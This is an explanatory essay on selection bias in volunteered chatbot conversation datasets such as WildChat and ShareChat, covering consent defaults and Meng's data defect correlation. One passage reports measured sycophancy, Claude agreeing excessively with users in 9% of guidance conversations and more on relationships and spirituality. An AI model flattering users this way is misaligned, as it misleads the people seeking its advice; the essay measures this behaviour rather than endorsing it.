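# Selection bias in volunteered chatbot conversations

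## What conversation data is used for and what a sample has to do

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store users' messages and the models' replies. The companies and outside researchers study these records to learn what people want from chatbots and how the chatbots treat them. Nobody studies all of the records. Some users agree to share their conversations, some refuse, and many are never asked. Selection bias is the error that arises when being in the data is related to what someone wants to measure. Volunteered conversations are especially prone to it because people who share may differ from people who don't, and the conversations they are willing to share may differ from their others.

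Published estimates of how many chatbot conversations concern emotional problems differ widely. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and two universities, put 1.9% of ChatGPT messages under relationships and personal reflection. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as emotionally motivated. The same year, Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI after reviewing Reddit, Quora and online articles by hand.

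Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. Anthropic's 2.9% includes coaching and leaves out fiction writing. But definitions don't explain all of it. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied OpenAI's own topic categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users got free chatbot access in return for sharing their conversations. Self-expression, a broad category that also includes small talk and role play, made up 16.7% of them, against 7.5% in OpenAI's global figures. Ma and colleagues warn that the two datasets differ in period, users and method, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. In their monthly figures, self-expression mostly stayed below 10% through 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Australians may have begun confiding in chatbots much more within half a year, but a change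 in who was using one free website seems at least as likely.

Collecting more conversations the same way would not remove selection bias. WildChat's first release already had about a million conversations, and a random sample of that size would estimate a true share of 5% to within about 0.04 of a percentage point. But that margin covers only random sampling error. If people who want to talk about a divorce close the consent screen, and people who want an essay corrected click through it, a larger sample will still underrepresent conversations about divorce.

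### Three uses of the same records

The most familiar use of conversation data is describing what people need. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists understanding "user needs and preferences" among the reasons for keeping conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for example, reports that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of the conversations studied. Of these conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money. These figures are all shares, so a sample suits this purpose only if it contains each kind of conversation in roughly its true proportion.

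Researchers also use conversations to measure how a deployed model behaves and what values it expresses. In the same study, Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of topics as well as on the model. If relationship conversations doubled from 12% to 24% of the guidance conversations and the other topics shrank in proportion, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%, even if Claude behaved the same way within each topic. Someone comparing two datasets could easily mistake that rise for a change in the model.

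Conversation data is also used for training. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, used their volunteered conversations to turn Llama 2, an open language model, into a chatbot. Anthropic used conversations less directly. Its researchers worked out how people push back against Claude's advice about relationships, then wrote artificial scenarios with the same patterns and trained newer models on those. Exact proportions matter less for training, and a developer may well want hard cases to be overrepresented. To test the newer models, for example, Anthropic used real conversations that people had sent in through the feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. Such a collection can't show how common sycophancy is, but it makes a reasonable stress test. A sample is less useful for these purposes if there is a kind of conversation that nobody sends in at all.

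### The survey vocabulary

Survey researchers named these problems long before chatbots existed. *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020) adapted their terms to studies in which people download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. Most of these terms apply directly to chatbots.

The *target population* is all the conversations, or all the users, that a finding is meant to describe. "Chatbot conversations" is too vague to define a target population. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while an earlier Anthropic study had put the figure at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products attract partly different users. If so, each figure can be right for its own population but wrong for the other.

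The *sampling frame* is the list from which a researcher draws a sample, and *coverage* is the extent to which that list includes the target population. For a chatbot company, the frame is usually a table of stored conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated public summary of ChatGPT use, covers only plans that individuals manage themselves. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and a larger sample from the same table would still omit them. OpenAI says that because of these omissions, the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

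In a *random sample*, records are selected by chance, and every record in the frame has a known probability of selection. Anthropic's 2.9% comes from a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations on Claude's Free and Pro plans. In a *volunteer sample*, people decide for themselves whether to take part. The two are easy to confuse when a researcher draws at random from volunteers. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 conversations picked at random from the English part of WildChat, after the removal of explicit and adversarial ones, and describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI". The random draw keeps the researchers' preferences from affecting which conversations were picked, but it doesn't correct for which users chose to contribute to WildChat.

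*Nonresponse* occurs when people who are asked to take part do not. It can go unnoticed in a sample that looks complete. Chatterji and colleagues call their 1.1 million conversations representative, and they did draw them at random from the sampling frame. But they left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, banned accounts and deleted conversations. The under-18s and the logged-out users are gaps in coverage. The opt-outs are nonresponse because those users had a choice and declined. Deleted conversations are harder to classify, since nobody asked about them one by one, but a person who deletes a conversation about an illness has surely, in effect, declined to share it. The sample therefore represents logged-in adults who left the training setting on and kept their history. People may be especially likely to delete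 emotional conversations, so the 1.9% may be too low, though this is a guess and the size of any error is unknown.

Researchers cannot even count the people who refused to take part in WildChat. Visitors had to accept a data-sharing agreement before they could type anything, so anyone put off by the agreement left no conversation.

The harm done by missing records depends on why they are missing. Suppose half of all conversations happen on phones, where 8% are emotional, and half on computers, where 2% are. The true rate is 5%. If phone users share 10% of their conversations and computer users share 30%, the data contain three computer conversations for every phone conversation, and the measured rate drops to 3.5%. If people on each device share emotional and ordinary conversations equally readily, the data are *missing at random*, which means that among records alike on the observed variables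 (here, the device), inclusion is unrelated to the quantity measured. Despite its name, the term does not mean that sharing is random across the whole population. A researcher who knows that phones account for half of all conversations can correct the error by counting phone conversations more heavily, which brings the estimate back to 5%.

If people on both devices share emotional conversations only half as readily as ordinary ones, the same correction gives about 2.6%. These data are *missing not at random*, which means that inclusion still depends on the quantity measured after the researcher has accounted for everything observed. The researcher can't detect the problem from the shared conversations, because the proportion of emotional conversations on each device looks believable and nothing shows what people held back. Boeschoten and colleagues recommend a questionnaire alongside any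 request for data, because knowing something about the people who refuse makes the first, fixable situation more likely.

### Counting users and counting conversations

Even if every user shared every conversation, the measured frequency of emotional conversations would depend on whether we count conversations or users. Suppose 100 users hold 1,000 conversations in a month. Ninety-five of them have two conversations each (190 in total), and the other five have 162 each (810 in total). If one of those five talks about loneliness in every conversation and nobody else ever does, 16.2% of conversations are emotional, but only 1% of users have had one.

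Suppose instead that the five heavy users only write code, while 30 of the light users each have one of their two conversations about a breakup. Then 3% of conversations are emotional, and 30% of users have had an emotional conversation. All four percentages are correct, but it would be a mistake to read 16.2% as one user in six.

Real use is about this uneven. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the later and larger version of WildChat has over 2.6 million users and nearly 4.7 million conversations, and nearly 95% of the users appear only once. By subtraction, the remaining 5% or so account for a little under half of the conversations. (WildChat has no accounts and identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so some of those one-time users are probably the same person on a different connection.)

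Heavy users also bring different tasks to chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, drew two samples from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. One had about 1,000 conversations from each day over six months, and the other had about 250 users for each number of active days, from one to fifty or more. The frequent users brought more complex and more professional tasks. People who went on to become frequent users already behaved differently early on. So a random sample of conversations leans toward the habits of people who come back often, even if no one declines to share their conversations.

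Messages are a third possible unit. Chatterji and colleagues drew one message from each conversation in their main sample, so a fifty-message conversation counts as much as a single question. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples messages directly, and its reported shares differ somewhat as a result. The choice particularly affects emotional topics. In the Australian data, conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 turns and translations averaged 1.35, so counting messages instead of conversations makes personal talk look more common.

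Anthropic's 6% figure for personal guidance lies somewhere between a finding about conversations and a finding about people. The researchers drew a million conversations and then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. The filter prevents one person from dominating the data, but someone with 200 conversations was still far more likely to appear in the original million than someone with two.

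Whether to count conversations or users depends on the question. A company estimating how often its model has to handle a distressed user needs to count conversations. A psychologist who wants to know how many people rely on a chatbot emotionally needs to count users, and probably to follow them over time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that any effects on well-being are probably concentrated in a small group, and may not show up when researchers average or sample across the whole platform. Anthropic did no user-level analysis for its 2.9% figure, and acknowledges that this makes emotional dependency hard to study.

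### Why anyone asks for consent

Privacy is the most obvious objection to collecting every conversation without asking users, which would be the best approach statistically. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, notes that WildChat conversations often contain private or identifying details, even though users agreed to publication and the creators masked the personal information their software could detect. It also argues that without such public data, only companies would know how people use chatbots. Outside researchers would often have no conversations to study if they didn't use volunteer samples.

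The law also favors collecting data from volunteers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data and pass it on, and researchers may then process it on the basis of the person's consent. Boeschoten and colleagues point out that when a company hands over records directly, researchers usually cannot contact the people who produced them, and the legal basis for further analysis can be doubtful. OpenAI trains on individual users' content unless they opt out, but on business customers' data only if the organization opts in.

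Trust also affects the data, though it is harder to define. People who think someone is watching may write differently. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that users had posted through public links, partly avoids this problem because the users chose to share afterwards, but it probably leans toward conversations they found appropriate or valuable. Collecting everything without asking would avoid the problem only until users found out, and many would then presumably stop typing what researchers most want to know about.

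Consent is required, but asking for it can bias the sample. Boeschoten and colleagues expected that losses at the consent step could be substantial and could be related to the topics under study. They suggested asking participants for less data. In their example, a study of teenagers' moods, software on the teenager's own device would classify the faces in photographs and send the researchers only the labels. They reasoned that a teenager might agree to share that they looked unhappy in a picture but refuse to share the picture itself.

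## How a conversation enters a dataset

A conversation can drop out of the data at several points besides the consent screen. Before reaching that screen, a person has to choose a chatbot, and the choice depends partly on what the person wants from it. A study of one chatbot therefore misses what people ask the others. In *ShareChat*, 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, were requests for information, compared with 34.2% of messages to ChatGPT.

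The type of account matters next. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), only users on its Free, Pro and Max plans can choose whether the company trains on their conversations. If a programmer asks Claude a question through an employer's account, that conversation is excluded, even if the programmer would have agreed to share it. People with eligible accounts then decide whether to share, and those who do can still withhold single conversations. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. Deleted chats also stay out of future training. The company then filters or obscures sensitive data in what remains, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Finally, analysts leave out conversations that don't suit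 their study, such as those in languages they can't read.

A conversation has to survive every step, so its chance of being in the data is the product of the chances at each one:

chance of inclusion = product × account × consent × not private or deleted × provider's filters × analyst's exclusions

Each factor is the chance that a conversation passes that step, given that it passed the earlier ones. The figures below are made-up examples for a coding question and a conversation about a failing marriage.

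| Step | Coding question | Marriage conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes place on the chatbot studied | 30% | 30% |
| Uses a consumer account | 50% | 95% |
| User allows sharing | 80% | 70% |
| Is not private or deleted | 95% | 75% |
| Passes the provider's filters | 98% | 90% |
| Analyst keeps it | 90% | 80% |
| **Ends up in the data** | **10.1%** | **10.8%** |

This dataset would contain the two kinds of conversation in almost the right proportion, but only by luck. Leaving out the business accounts removes half of the coding questions, which offsets the heavier losses of marriage conversations at later steps. Fixing one step can therefore make the final figure worse. If the researcher also obtained the business accounts, and the chances at the later steps stayed the same, the data would include 20.1% of coding questions and 11.3% of marriage conversations. Coding would then look almost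 1.8 times as common, relative to marriage trouble, as it really is.

Some conversations can also enter a dataset after a user has turned training off. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company may still use chats that its safety classifiers flag, for purposes such as detecting harmful content. It may also use conversations that people submit with the feedback buttons. These may be the only conversations from users who opted out that reach a training dataset, and they would be very unrepresentative of what those users normally talk about.

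### What users see before they type

WildChat collected conversations through two chatbots, one using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and one using GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers publish AI models and demonstrations. Visitors didn't need an account. After they accepted the data-sharing agreement, they got a clearer warning than most collections give, a pop-up asking them to confirm the words "I agree that my data may be published or shared".

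Zhao and colleagues believe most of the users had some connection to the IT community, and they point out that links to the service circulated on several Reddit forums. They warn that this might produce an excess of coding questions. But in a sample of 1,000 conversations they classified, coding made up only 6.7%, while help with writing, including creative writing, made up 61.9%.

Free access probably mattered as much as the choice of website. About 16% of users' internet addresses were in Russia and 10% in China, two countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Some visitors also came for things they may not have wanted to type into a registered account. Zhao and colleagues found one widely circulated prompt for generating explicit stories 3,903 times, from 211 users. The mix of visitors may also have changed when the creators suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save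 money.

The other large public collection of the period, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), came from a free site where people could try out language models without registering. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to a single model or use Chatbot Arena, which showed them two models side by side and let them vote for the better answer. The researchers regularly published rankings of the models to keep people interested.

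According to Zheng and colleagues, most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. They may ask a riddle or a programming question just to see which model gets it right. In a sample of 100,000 English conversations, Zheng and colleagues found that most questions concerned coding and software. They also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in batches. Nearly half of the million conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model.

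The request for consent was less conspicuous than on WildChat. Visitors accepted terms of use that let the researchers release their conversations, and Zheng and colleagues describe no separate pop-up about publication. Many visitors presumably accepted the terms without reading them and had little idea that strangers would see what they wrote.

The two projects also handled personal information differently. WildChat's creators masked it but kept the conversations, while Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole LMSYS conversations that contained identifying information. A detailed account of a family quarrel is therefore more likely to be removed than a request for a sorting algorithm. Some of the published LMSYS data was evidently masked as well, because Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found placeholders such as numbered names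 in 28.2% of the LMSYS conversations they examined.

ShareChat collected conversations without asking users in advance. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all let users create public links to their conversations. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, for addresses in the format of these links, and collected 142,808 conversations. The dataset therefore includes only conversations that users chose to share and whose links the Archive had saved. Of these, 102,740 came from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude. The researchers cannot tell how much of that imbalance comes from people's sharing habits and how much from their own method of finding links.

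People whose conversations appear in *ShareChat* knowingly made them public, but most probably didn't expect them to end up in a research dataset. Many probably hadn't planned to share when they started typing, though someone trying to get a funny answer from Grok for their followers had. The conversations are longer than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, averaging 4.62 turns compared with 2.02, perhaps because people seldom think a single question and answer is worth sharing.

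Researchers can also ask people to donate their logs, either by downloading and sharing their records, as Boeschoten and colleagues do, or by installing a plugin such as ShareLM. Both methods attract people who are willing to go to some trouble for research. People who donate an old archive had those conversations before the researcher asked for them, while people who install a plugin know from then on that their conversations may go to researchers.

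These design differences affect the conversations in ways that are hard to see by eye. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to predict which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. They first deleted markers that would reveal the source, such as the name placeholders. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. When choosing only between WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, it was right 72.5% of the time, or 68.8% using only the first message.

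Differences in topic, task, follow-up behavior and length explain little of the difference between collections. Suh and Chang took pairs of collections and selected conversations so that both sides had the same mix of these features. Accuracy at telling the collections apart fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points and stayed between 75% and 83%, where chance is 50%. Some of the remaining difference comes from the periods, models and filters of the collections rather than from who volunteered. Even two releases of WildChat, collected through free chatbots of the same kind, could be told apart 62.8% of the time.

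### Counting the losses

For most datasets, outsiders don't know how many conversations were lost at each step, but WildChat's creators have published counts for the last few steps. Their larger collection began with 4,804,190 conversations. They removed 60,854 that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged for sexual content involving minors. According to the description of *WildChat-4.8M*, they then removed another 1,543,476 that either the same tool or a second one, Detoxify, had flagged as toxic. The public version has 3,199,860 conversations, a third fewer than the original collection.

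The toxic conversations remain in a restricted version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, but researchers have to apply for access, and the creators turn down vague requests. Most people will use the filtered version, and the filter probably changes more than the amount of abuse in it. If one flagged message is enough to remove a conversation, long conversations are more likely to be removed than short ones. A person asking for help after an assault may also use the same words as a person writing violent fiction.

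The choice of filter also makes a large difference. In the first release, Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of the two tools flagged 10.46% of users' turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. Requiring both tools to agree would have removed far fewer messages but let more toxic ones through. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that most of the messages only one tool had flagged were toxic.

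Analysts then remove more conversations. Zhao and colleagues had assembled 1,054,528 conversations for the first release and held back 14,743 for a benchmark, leaving 1,039,785. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* started from these and kept only the 478,498 in English (46%). It excluded conversations in which the chatbot refused immediately and nothing else happened, along with those labeled explicit, adversarial or impossible to classify, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Each English conversation that remained after the exclusions therefore had at least a 21% chance of being selected.

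These cuts are sensible for a study whose annotators need to understand what they read, but they limit which conversations its results describe. The researchers found that in 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no sign of noticing. Including the immediate refusals could lower or raise that figure, depending on whether the users who were refused complained or left. The figure also excludes the Chinese and Russian speakers who made up a large part of WildChat and may have had fewer other ways to use ChatGPT.

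### Default settings

At companies, the consent step often comes down to the position of a switch. Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on people's chats with Claude unless its safety systems had flagged a chat, the user had reported it, or the user had explicitly opted in. On August 28, 2025, the company announced that it would ask everyone on its consumer plans whether it could use their chats and coding sessions. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up, which they could put off for a while, but after October 8 they had to choose in order to go on using Claude. (The original deadline was September 28.)

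The pop-up's design attracted criticism. The Verge reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that the pop-up displayed a notice of the updated terms in large letters above a big black "Accept" button. The switch that allowed training was below in smaller print, already set to "On". The Verge warned that many people might click "Accept" without reading what they were agreeing to.

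The choice applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. Anthropic would keep data for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days, as before, if not. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* adds that the company deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, but may keep it for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it as breaking the rules. The change covered Claude Code, the company's coding tool, for people who used it with a consumer account, but excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and access through the programming interface.

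Anthropic presented this as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used", which sounds like opt-in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is the better guide to who ends up in the data, because anyone who clicked the most prominent button was included, and users had to notice the switch and move it to keep their data out. It differs from an ordinary opt-out system, though, because a person who never responded would eventually have lost access to Claude instead of being included.

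The sharing switch's default setting can greatly change who ends up in the dataset. Out of 100 users, for example, 10 might want to share their chats, 20 might object, and 70 might click whatever closes the pop-up. If the switch is preset to "Off", only the 10 who want to share are included, but if it is preset to "On", the 70 are included too, for a total of 80. The larger dataset probably represents the whole group of users better, but for most of the people in it, consent means only that they clicked a button.

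Training on chats by default is now common. ConductAtlas, which publishes summaries of company policies, describes the Anthropic policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 as allowing training unless users opt out. OpenAI treats individual users the same way. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that researchers compared the privacy documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six used chats for training by default. Only some let users opt out. Google had said it would train on teenagers' data only if they opted in, so its dataset could mix data collected under two consent rules that probably produce very different rates of sharing.

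Anthropic's announcement and help pages don't give the share of users who leave the training switch on, and Stanford HAI reports no consent rate for any of the six companies. If 95% of users allow training, those who decline would have to be extremely unusual to distort most findings, but if 50% do, moderate differences would be enough. The companies presumably know their rates and could publish them without revealing anything about any single person.

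### Writing differently for an audience

Even a dataset that included every conversation could mislead if people write differently when they know someone may read their conversations. Suppose a man wants to tell a chatbot that he drinks too much, but after seeing WildChat's consent screen he asks how to help a friend who does. His conversation passes every filter, but a reader would probably think he came about a friend.

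Weighting can't correct this. If people with drinking problems are underrepresented, a researcher can give more weight to the ones in the data, provided the data identifies them. But counting this man's conversation twice would only add a second conversation with someone worried about a friend. His case is different from selection bias, which concerns which conversations are in the data, because the conversation he would otherwise have had never took place.

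Psychologists call such changes the Hawthorne effect. *ShareChat* describes it as one of the main weaknesses of datasets whose users know they are being recorded, and predicts that those users will behave in more socially acceptable ways. The paper doesn't measure the effect, and its comparison of toxic messages doesn't fit it very well. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' turns in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat. WildChat's users had agreed twice to publication, so if being watched made people behave much better, its rate should have been among the lower ones. LMSYS-Chat-1M, where consent was less conspicuous, was at about 3.1%, although that figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 conversations.

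Anonymity is a likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. To them, a public dataset without names may feel more private than a ChatGPT account linked to an email address. But we can't tell from the toxicity figures how much is due to selection and how much to changed behavior. Some visitors may have come to WildChat because they wanted explicit stories, while others may have come for ordinary reasons and become bolder because nobody knew who they were. WildChat's users may even have been holding back, since nobody knows how often the same people write such things in private.

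Measuring changed behavior properly requires conversations from the same people before and after they learned about the recording. Anthropic's pop-up came close to creating these conditions, because each existing user first saw it at a particular moment. The company could check whether people who left the switch on began to avoid certain subjects afterwards, if it accounted for new models and other changes during the same weeks.

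People wrote the conversations in donated archives before anyone asked for them, so the researcher's request did not affect what they wrote. But a donor who can review the archive first may remove some conversations, such as one about his drinking, and that problem will then be missing from the data.

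## The arithmetic of selection bias

A made-up example shows how large selection bias can be. Suppose people have had 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 50,000 (5%) concern emotional problems. Users agree to share 10% of their other conversations but only 5% of the emotional ones. A researcher therefore receives 95,000 other conversations and 2,500 emotional ones, or 97,500 in all, and finds that 2.56% are emotional, just over half the true figure of 5%.

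### Bias as a covariance

In general, the bias depends on two numbers for each conversation in the target population. One is the quantity being measured, which here is 1 if the conversation is emotional and 0 if it isn't. The other is the chance that the conversation ends up in the data, which here is 0.05 or 0.10.

Adding up all the chances gives the number of conversations the researcher can expect to receive. Multiplying each chance by the quantity measured before adding gives the expected number of emotional ones. The mean in the volunteer sample is the second sum divided by the first. Dividing both sums by the size of the population turns them into averages without changing the result:

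volunteer mean ≈ average of (chance × quantity) ÷ average chance

The bias is this mean minus the true mean, which is just the average quantity. Putting both over the same denominator gives:

bias ≈ [average of (chance × quantity) − average chance × average quantity] ÷ average chance

The part in square brackets is the definition of a covariance, a measure of how two numbers vary together. It is positive if conversations with higher values tend to have a higher chance of inclusion, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. So the formula becomes:

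bias ≈ covariance of chance and quantity ÷ average chance

In the example, the average of chance times quantity is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, because only the emotional 5% contribute. The average chance is 0.0975, and multiplying it by the true mean of 0.05 gives 0.004875. Subtracting this from 0.0025 gives a covariance of −0.002375. Dividing the covariance by the average chance gives −0.0244, or −2.44 percentage points, which is the gap between 2.56% and 5%.

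The same formula works for quantities that aren't yes-or-no, such as conversation length or a score for how sycophantic the chatbot was. Only a conversation's overall chance of inclusion matters, not the step at which it drops out. In the earlier example of coding questions and marriage conversations, the overall chances were nearly equal, so the covariance, and therefore the bias, was close to zero.

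### Meng's identity

The covariance formula is approximate because it uses chances of inclusion, and a real sample may by luck contain a few more or fewer emotional conversations than expected. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng removed the approximation by replacing each chance with 1 if the unit is in the data and 0 if it isn't. The average of these values is *f*, the share of the population included.

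The rest is a short step. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). For a variable that is 1 for a share *f* of the population and 0 for everyone else, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by *f* leaves √((1 − f)/f), so:

error = data defect correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of the quantity

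Meng stresses that this is plain algebra and needs no assumption about how people came to be in the data. It holds for a random sample, for WildChat and for conversations found on a hard drive.

The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the whole target population, between being in the data and the quantity measured. In the example it is about −0.037, and it would be only −0.075 if users shared no emotional conversations and the dataset stayed the same size. Most researchers would call a correlation of −0.037 negligible, but correlations between two yes-or-no variables have narrow limits when one answer is much rarer than the other, and Meng warns against judging their size by intuition.

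Each question asked of a dataset has its own data defect correlation. The same 97,500 conversations might give an almost perfect estimate of how many people write to the chatbot on Sundays. The analyst's choice of which conversations to discard also affects the correlation.

The middle factor depends on the share of conversations included, not the number. With 9.75% included, it is 3.04, whether that means 97,500 conversations out of a million or 9.75 million out of a hundred million. It would be 1 if half were included, and 0 if all were.

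The standard deviation of the quantity measures how difficult the problem is. If every conversation were emotional, any one of them would give the right answer, and the standard deviation would be 0. For a yes-or-no quantity, the standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split. For a true share of 5%, it is 0.218. Multiplying −0.037 by 3.04 and 0.218 reproduces the error of −2.44 points, apart from rounding.

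### Effective sample size

A researcher who doesn't know about the selection will probably use the standard formula for a 95% margin of error, which assumes a random sample. For 97,500 conversations, of which 2.56% are emotional, the formula gives about ±0.1 percentage points. The researcher would report a range of roughly 2.5% to 2.7%, although the true share is 5%.

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the biased data. The expected squared error of a random sample is the squared standard deviation divided by the sample size, if the sample is a small part of the population. Setting that equal to the squared error of the volunteer sample gives:

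effective sample size ≈ (standard deviation ÷ error)²

Here the effective sample size is (0.218 ÷ 0.0244)², or about 80. In Meng's identity, it equals f/(1 − f) divided by the square of the data defect correlation. Because the correlation is squared, small improvements in who takes part raise the effective sample size considerably. Meng calculates that reducing the correlation by 20% raises the effective sample size by more than half.

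A random sample of 80 conversations would contain about four emotional ones, and its estimate would typically be off by 2.4 points in either direction. Its margin of error would be nearly ±5 points, so people would know not to base a policy on it. The volunteer sample's estimate is about as wrong but looks fifty times more precise. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

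Suppose the chatbot grows to 100 million conversations and people share exactly as before. The researcher receives 9.75 million of them and still finds 2.56%. The margin of error shrinks to about ±0.01 points, but the effective sample size is still 80. With a population of one million, the error is 37 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. With 100 million, it is 367 times. For a fixed data defect correlation, this ratio grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

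Random sampling avoids this problem because its data defect correlation arises only by chance and shrinks as the population grows. The correlation is typically about 0.001 in either direction for a population of a million, and about 0.0001 for a population of a hundred million. In volunteered data, the correlation can come from people's reluctance to share certain conversations, such as one about a divorce, and that reluctance doesn't shrink as the chatbot gains users.

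Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election, using a large survey in which people reported how they would vote. He compared their answers with the actual result and found a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support. With that correlation, an estimate based on the answers of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

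Meng could calculate this only because the election had taken place. Nobody can estimate the data defect correlation from the sample alone, because that requires comparing people in the sample with people outside it. Meng suggests borrowing values from similar studies where the true answer later became known, and testing how much a result would change if the correlation were that large. Few such values exist for chatbot conversations, and the companies hold the best comparison data.

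### Vaccination surveys as a test

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All three surveys aimed to describe US adults.

| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
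| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | invitations in Facebook's news feed | +17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | texts and emails to households | +14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | a panel recruited by mail from a random sample of addresses | +4.2 points |

The official counts may also have been somewhat wrong. Even if they were off by 5%, the errors of the two largest surveys would have been 14 to 20 points and 11 to 17 points, far larger than their margins of error. The Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider 95% intervals, which contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

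Bradley and colleagues calculate that the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10 in April 2021. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, so the survey's main weaknesses were in who uses Facebook and who answers. OpenAI's random sample of its stored conversations has similar limits.

Education helps explain the error. People without a college degree were underrepresented in the Delphi–Facebook data by nearly 20 points and were less likely to have been vaccinated, but the survey's weights did not correct for education. The Household Pulse adjusted for both education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. The people who answered must have differed from those who didn't in some other way, or some of the answers must have been wrong.

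The result also holds outside the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) examined the Indian edition of the Facebook survey, which had about 25,000 responses a week. The survey overestimated first-dose vaccination by 37 points on average, and its median effective sample size was 2. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week was off by 14 points on average. It was designed as a probability sample, but this did not protect it from nonresponse.

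The Indian figures also show why comparing data defect correlations between datasets is risky. The correlation in the Indian Facebook survey averaged 0.0038, about half the 0.0073 in the American one, yet the Indian error was three times as large. India's survey reached a much smaller share of a much larger population, so the middle factor in Meng's identity was 213, compared with 33 in the United States.

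### Averages, trends and rankings

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Delphi–Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to an early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, but they object to judging the survey by a single national average. They had built it to detect sudden local rises in illness, which required many responses from every area every day. A steady bias does little harm for that purpose. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone sick in their community closely followed official case rates.

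Much of the dispute concerned rankings of the states by vaccination rate. Bradley and colleagues found that in March 2021 the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's. The rank correlation was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Reinhart and Tibshirani answered that ranking the states was very hard then, because vaccination rates in most states were still between 20% and 40%. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did on March 27. A sample of 20 people, the effective size in the early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper, couldn't rank 50 states at all.

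The ranking improved as the differences between states grew. By May the rank correlation was 0.78, according to Bradley and colleagues' published figures. The data defect correlation mostly rose that spring, which would suggest that the data was getting worse.

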